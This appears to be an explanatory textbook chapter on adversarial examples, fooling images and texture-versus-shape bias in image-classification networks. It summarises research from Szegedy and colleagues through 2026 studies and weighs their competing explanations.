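Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs to find out which parts a network's label depended on. Other researchers altered whole photographs or made new images to find cases where a network's label differs from a person's. Some of these images look normal to people but get a wrong label, while others look like nothing in particular but are labeled with high confidence.

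### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an image deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in 2013. They took a photograph and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they reduced the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label together.

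They tested AlexNet, the billion-weight network that Le and colleagues had trained on YouTube frames, and several small networks for handwritten digits. The search succeeded for every image they tried. After the changes, AlexNet labelled every photograph in a random selection "ostrich". Each colour value ranged from 0 to 1, and the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

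Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When the researchers added noise with an average size of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became barely readable, but a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

They then tested whether the changes work only because of chance features of one network's training. They split 60,000 training digits in half, trained three networks, and altered test images to fool the first network. The table shows how many of these images each network misclassified.

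| Network | Smallest change that fools the first network | Same change enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same training half | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other training half | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes had little effect on the network trained on other images, which misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits anyway. The enlarged changes did mislead it, so the weakness is not just an accident of one training run. None of these three networks was convolutional, and Szegedy and colleagues give no such figures for AlexNet.

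"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. Small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples, but limits this large don't prove that they exist, because a real change may grow much less than the limit allows.

### How tiny changes add up

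Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear classifier.

Suppose we raise every colour value with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes raises the score, so the total is

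change in score = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of colour values. AlexNet's input has 150,528 of them. If ε is 0.004, about one step in 255, and m is 0.01, the score rises by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 6. In the earlier softmax example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 6 to the last score raises that category's probability from 0.09 to 0.98. With only 100 colour values, the score would rise by just 0.004.

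This also explains why random noise changes the score much less. If each value rises or falls at random, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change is 0.004 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.016.

A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% got 99% wrong after a change to the images that left the digits readable. AlexNet is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks with ReLUs behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. They changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with a smaller change, moving each colour value by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

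On this account, adversarial examples carry over from one network to another because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for the deep network and a classifier designed to respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights do not explain all the shared mistakes.

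*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave linearly. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay on, so the space of possible images divides into many regions, and the network is linear within each one. The paper found that a photograph and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more boundaries than a random one. This refutes the strict version of the linear explanation. A looser version may still hold, because small changes keep adding up if most of the slopes keep their sign when some units switch on or off.

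### Confident labels for meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that people cannot recognise but that Caffe's version of AlexNet labels with high confidence. Their program stored the highest-scoring image so far for each of the 1,000 categories. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the stored image in every category where it scored higher.

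In one version, the program changed individual pixels, which produced images like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was 21.59%, but 45 categories had an image that reached at least 99%. In the other version, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the median was 88.11%, similar to that for real photographs.

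People would not guess the categories of the patterned images, but many of the images make some sense once the label is known. The "starfish" is orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The program rewarded anything that distinguished one category from the other 999, so the baseball did not need a round outline. Removing some copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network tends to learn small and medium-sized patterns rather than the overall structure of an object.

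These results seem to conflict with the class images of Simonyan and colleagues, in which people could make out dogs' faces and foxes' ears. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used the same kind of activation maximisation, but continued until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty like the one Simonyan and colleagues had used made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

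Both sets of pictures can therefore reflect what the network has learned. Many different images produce a high score, and the penalty favours those that look more natural to people. A recognisable ear in a picture shows that ears count towards the label "fox", but it does not show that the network needs ears, eyes and fur to be arranged as they are on a fox.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training task, in which the network learns how probable each label is for a given image, not how probable the image is. Softmax divides all the probability among 1,000 categories, and none of them is "something else". Red stitching on white is better evidence for a baseball than for a weasel, even if the picture shows neither.

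The researchers retrained the network with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st category for meaningless images, and its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into that category. People had made these pictures with the same kind of formula as the fooling images, so the network had learned to detect the formula's style rather than a lack of meaning.

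Goodfellow and colleagues thought the search was largely unnecessary. When they gave random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, it assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98% of cases. They attributed the patterns in the fooling images to the search method. The formula explains some of the symmetry and repetition, but not why the starfish image is orange and blue. Changing single pixels also worked much less well on ImageNet than on digits.

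Some fooling images also fool other networks. A second network with the same design but different starting weights gave about 64% of the patterned images the same label as the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the share was about a fifth. The images therefore contain some patterns that many networks learn and others that only one network learns.

### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

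If small patterns are enough for a confident label, a network may recognise a cat by its fur and make little use of its outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A program made 1,280 of them from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, clock and bottle. All four networks in the study had recognised every original photograph.

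Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose a category. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The table covers only the answers that matched one or the other.

| | Answers that match the shape | Answers that match the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50, a 50-layer network | 22.1% | 77.9% |
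| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks chose the texture more often than the shape, but AlexNet's preference was mild. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes, but these people still often chose them. In a control experiment, the researchers filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white, which weakened the networks' preference for texture.

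Part of the reason may be that ImageNet does not require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process only small patches and cannot learn how the patches fit together, so they cannot recognise an object's overall shape. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, a BagNet had a top-5 error of 13.6%, lower than a single AlexNet's 18.2%.

To remove this shortcut, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the category, but the large shapes mostly survived. After training on these images, ResNet-50 classified by shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute the reliance on texture to the training images.

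They also report that stylised training makes networks more robust, but this may be due more to the wider variety of training images than to the preference for shape. On a standard test with 15 kinds of damage to the image, such as noise, blur and fog, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images had an error score of 76.7. Training on both ordinary and stylised images lowered the score to 69.3, but training on stylised images alone, which produced the strong preference for shape, raised it to 77.3.

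### Challenges to the texture account

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how the mixed images were made. The texture also carries colour and pieces of outline, and covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

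They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict, and still lose little accuracy when texture is missing. To measure reliance, they weakened one property at a time. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, or smoothed surfaces while keeping strong edges to reduce texture. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network kept, along with the results for 20 people.

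| | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 pieces | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 pieces | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. But the comparison between the columns is uneven, because by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture while shuffling the small pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. These problems may account for part of the difference between 80% and 28%, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial reliance on texture.

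Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks saw the same images. Basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more than people's on the small shuffled pieces, and modern training of the same design removed much of that difference. CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, came closest to people. ResNet-50 networks also relied more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained them on satellite images, and more on colour for several kinds of medical image.

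The two studies differ less than their titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues had already written that the bias came from the data, not the design. Both groups also found that the networks depend on small patterns more than people do. The remaining dispute is partly about whether a short piece of outline counts as shape or texture.

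Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the score itself. The percentage of shape answers is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. Restricting the answers to 16 categories also hides how often networks identify neither the shape nor the texture. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose among all the ImageNet labels, the top guess matched the shape in only 4% of the mixed images on average, and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about the textures too.

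Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images and measures how high the networks rank the correct label. Convolutional networks ranked it first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. The test doesn't force the networks to choose between shape and texture, but it takes the shapes from categories such as clocks and the textures from others such as strawberries. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how hard the categories are.

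### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs also contain patterns that help to predict the label but, unlike texture, are too faint for people to notice. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even one that makes no sense to people. They call a pattern non-robust if it is useful in ordinary photographs but a tiny change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong category. On this view, an adversarial change works by replacing, for example, the faint pattern for "dog" with the one for "cat".

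To test this, they trained a network on small photographs in ten categories. They then altered each training photograph so that the network gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored the altered photograph under that label. To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

In the stricter version, every category had a fixed replacement. Suppose dogs become "cat" and cats become "bird":

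| Photograph | Visible animal | Faint pattern | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered dog, for training | dog | cat | cat |
| Altered cat, for training | cat | bird | bird |
| Normal dog, for testing | dog | dog | the network must choose |

The new network will call the normal dog a cat if it has learned from the visible animals, but will answer correctly if it has learned from the faint patterns. It classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, it classified 63.3% correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 64.4% and 87.9%.

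If a network's labels depend partly on such patterns, an explanation that mentions only fur and ears is incomplete, and constraints that make generated images look natural would hide some of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people unless training itself discourages networks from relying on these patterns.

Several replies accepted the result but drew narrower conclusions from it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an alteration can add a weak trace of a visible pattern. A simple classifier that used only robust patterns and was trained on the randomly labelled photographs was right for 23.5% of normal ones, so the 63.3% does not all come from invisible patterns. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the figure for ImageNet.) Goh considers the stricter experiment, with fixed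 replacement labels, sound because the classifier was right for only 6.81% there, which is worse than guessing.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. A new network gave the intended wrong label to 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. When Nakkiran used these images to repeat the experiment with fixed replacements, the new network correctly labelled only 2.5% of normal photographs. The alterations in these images evidently contained no pattern useful for recognising normal photographs.

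In another experiment, Nakkiran trained a network to tell black images from white ones after giving 10% of them the wrong label. Black and white pixels were 2 apart on the scale used, so no small change could make a black image look white. The network was robust early in training, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to reverse most answers. Overfitting can therefore produce adversarial examples even when the images contain no useful hidden pattern.

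Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned how useful the patterns are. It argued that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The original experiment still shows that some of these patterns help predict labels in ordinary supervised training.

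### The same mistake from different causes

Ordinary adversarial examples fooled Nakkiran's first network 99.6% of the time, and the special ones 98.6%. Nakkiran could not have told the two kinds apart from the network's answers alone and had to train further networks to find the difference. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and reserves the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data.

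Tests of shape and texture also show which cue determined the label, but not where in the network the other cue lost its influence. A network that labels the mixed image "elephant" may have no units that respond to the outline of a cat, or it may have such units but give them little weight in the last layers. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found shape information in the deeper layers of networks that did not consistently use it.

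In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples largely because features share units. The earlier example with six features and four units shows how this could work. Grass turns on units 2 and 4, and the car detector computes ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1). Suppose a small change to a photograph of grass adds a faint dog signal and a faint window signal, each of strength 0.3. Both signals use unit 1, which rises to 0.6, so the car detector outputs 0.6 although nothing in the picture resembles a car. If every feature had its own unit, the car detector would stay at zero.

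*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links adversarial examples to this kind of interference. It notes that researchers do not yet know whether networks mostly suppress the interference or use it.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the network was, and that training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they report only that training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. Such training might reduce superposition as a side effect while making the network robust in some other way. To show that superposition makes such a network easier to fool, researchers would have to change the superposition directly and measure whether the network becomes harder to fool.
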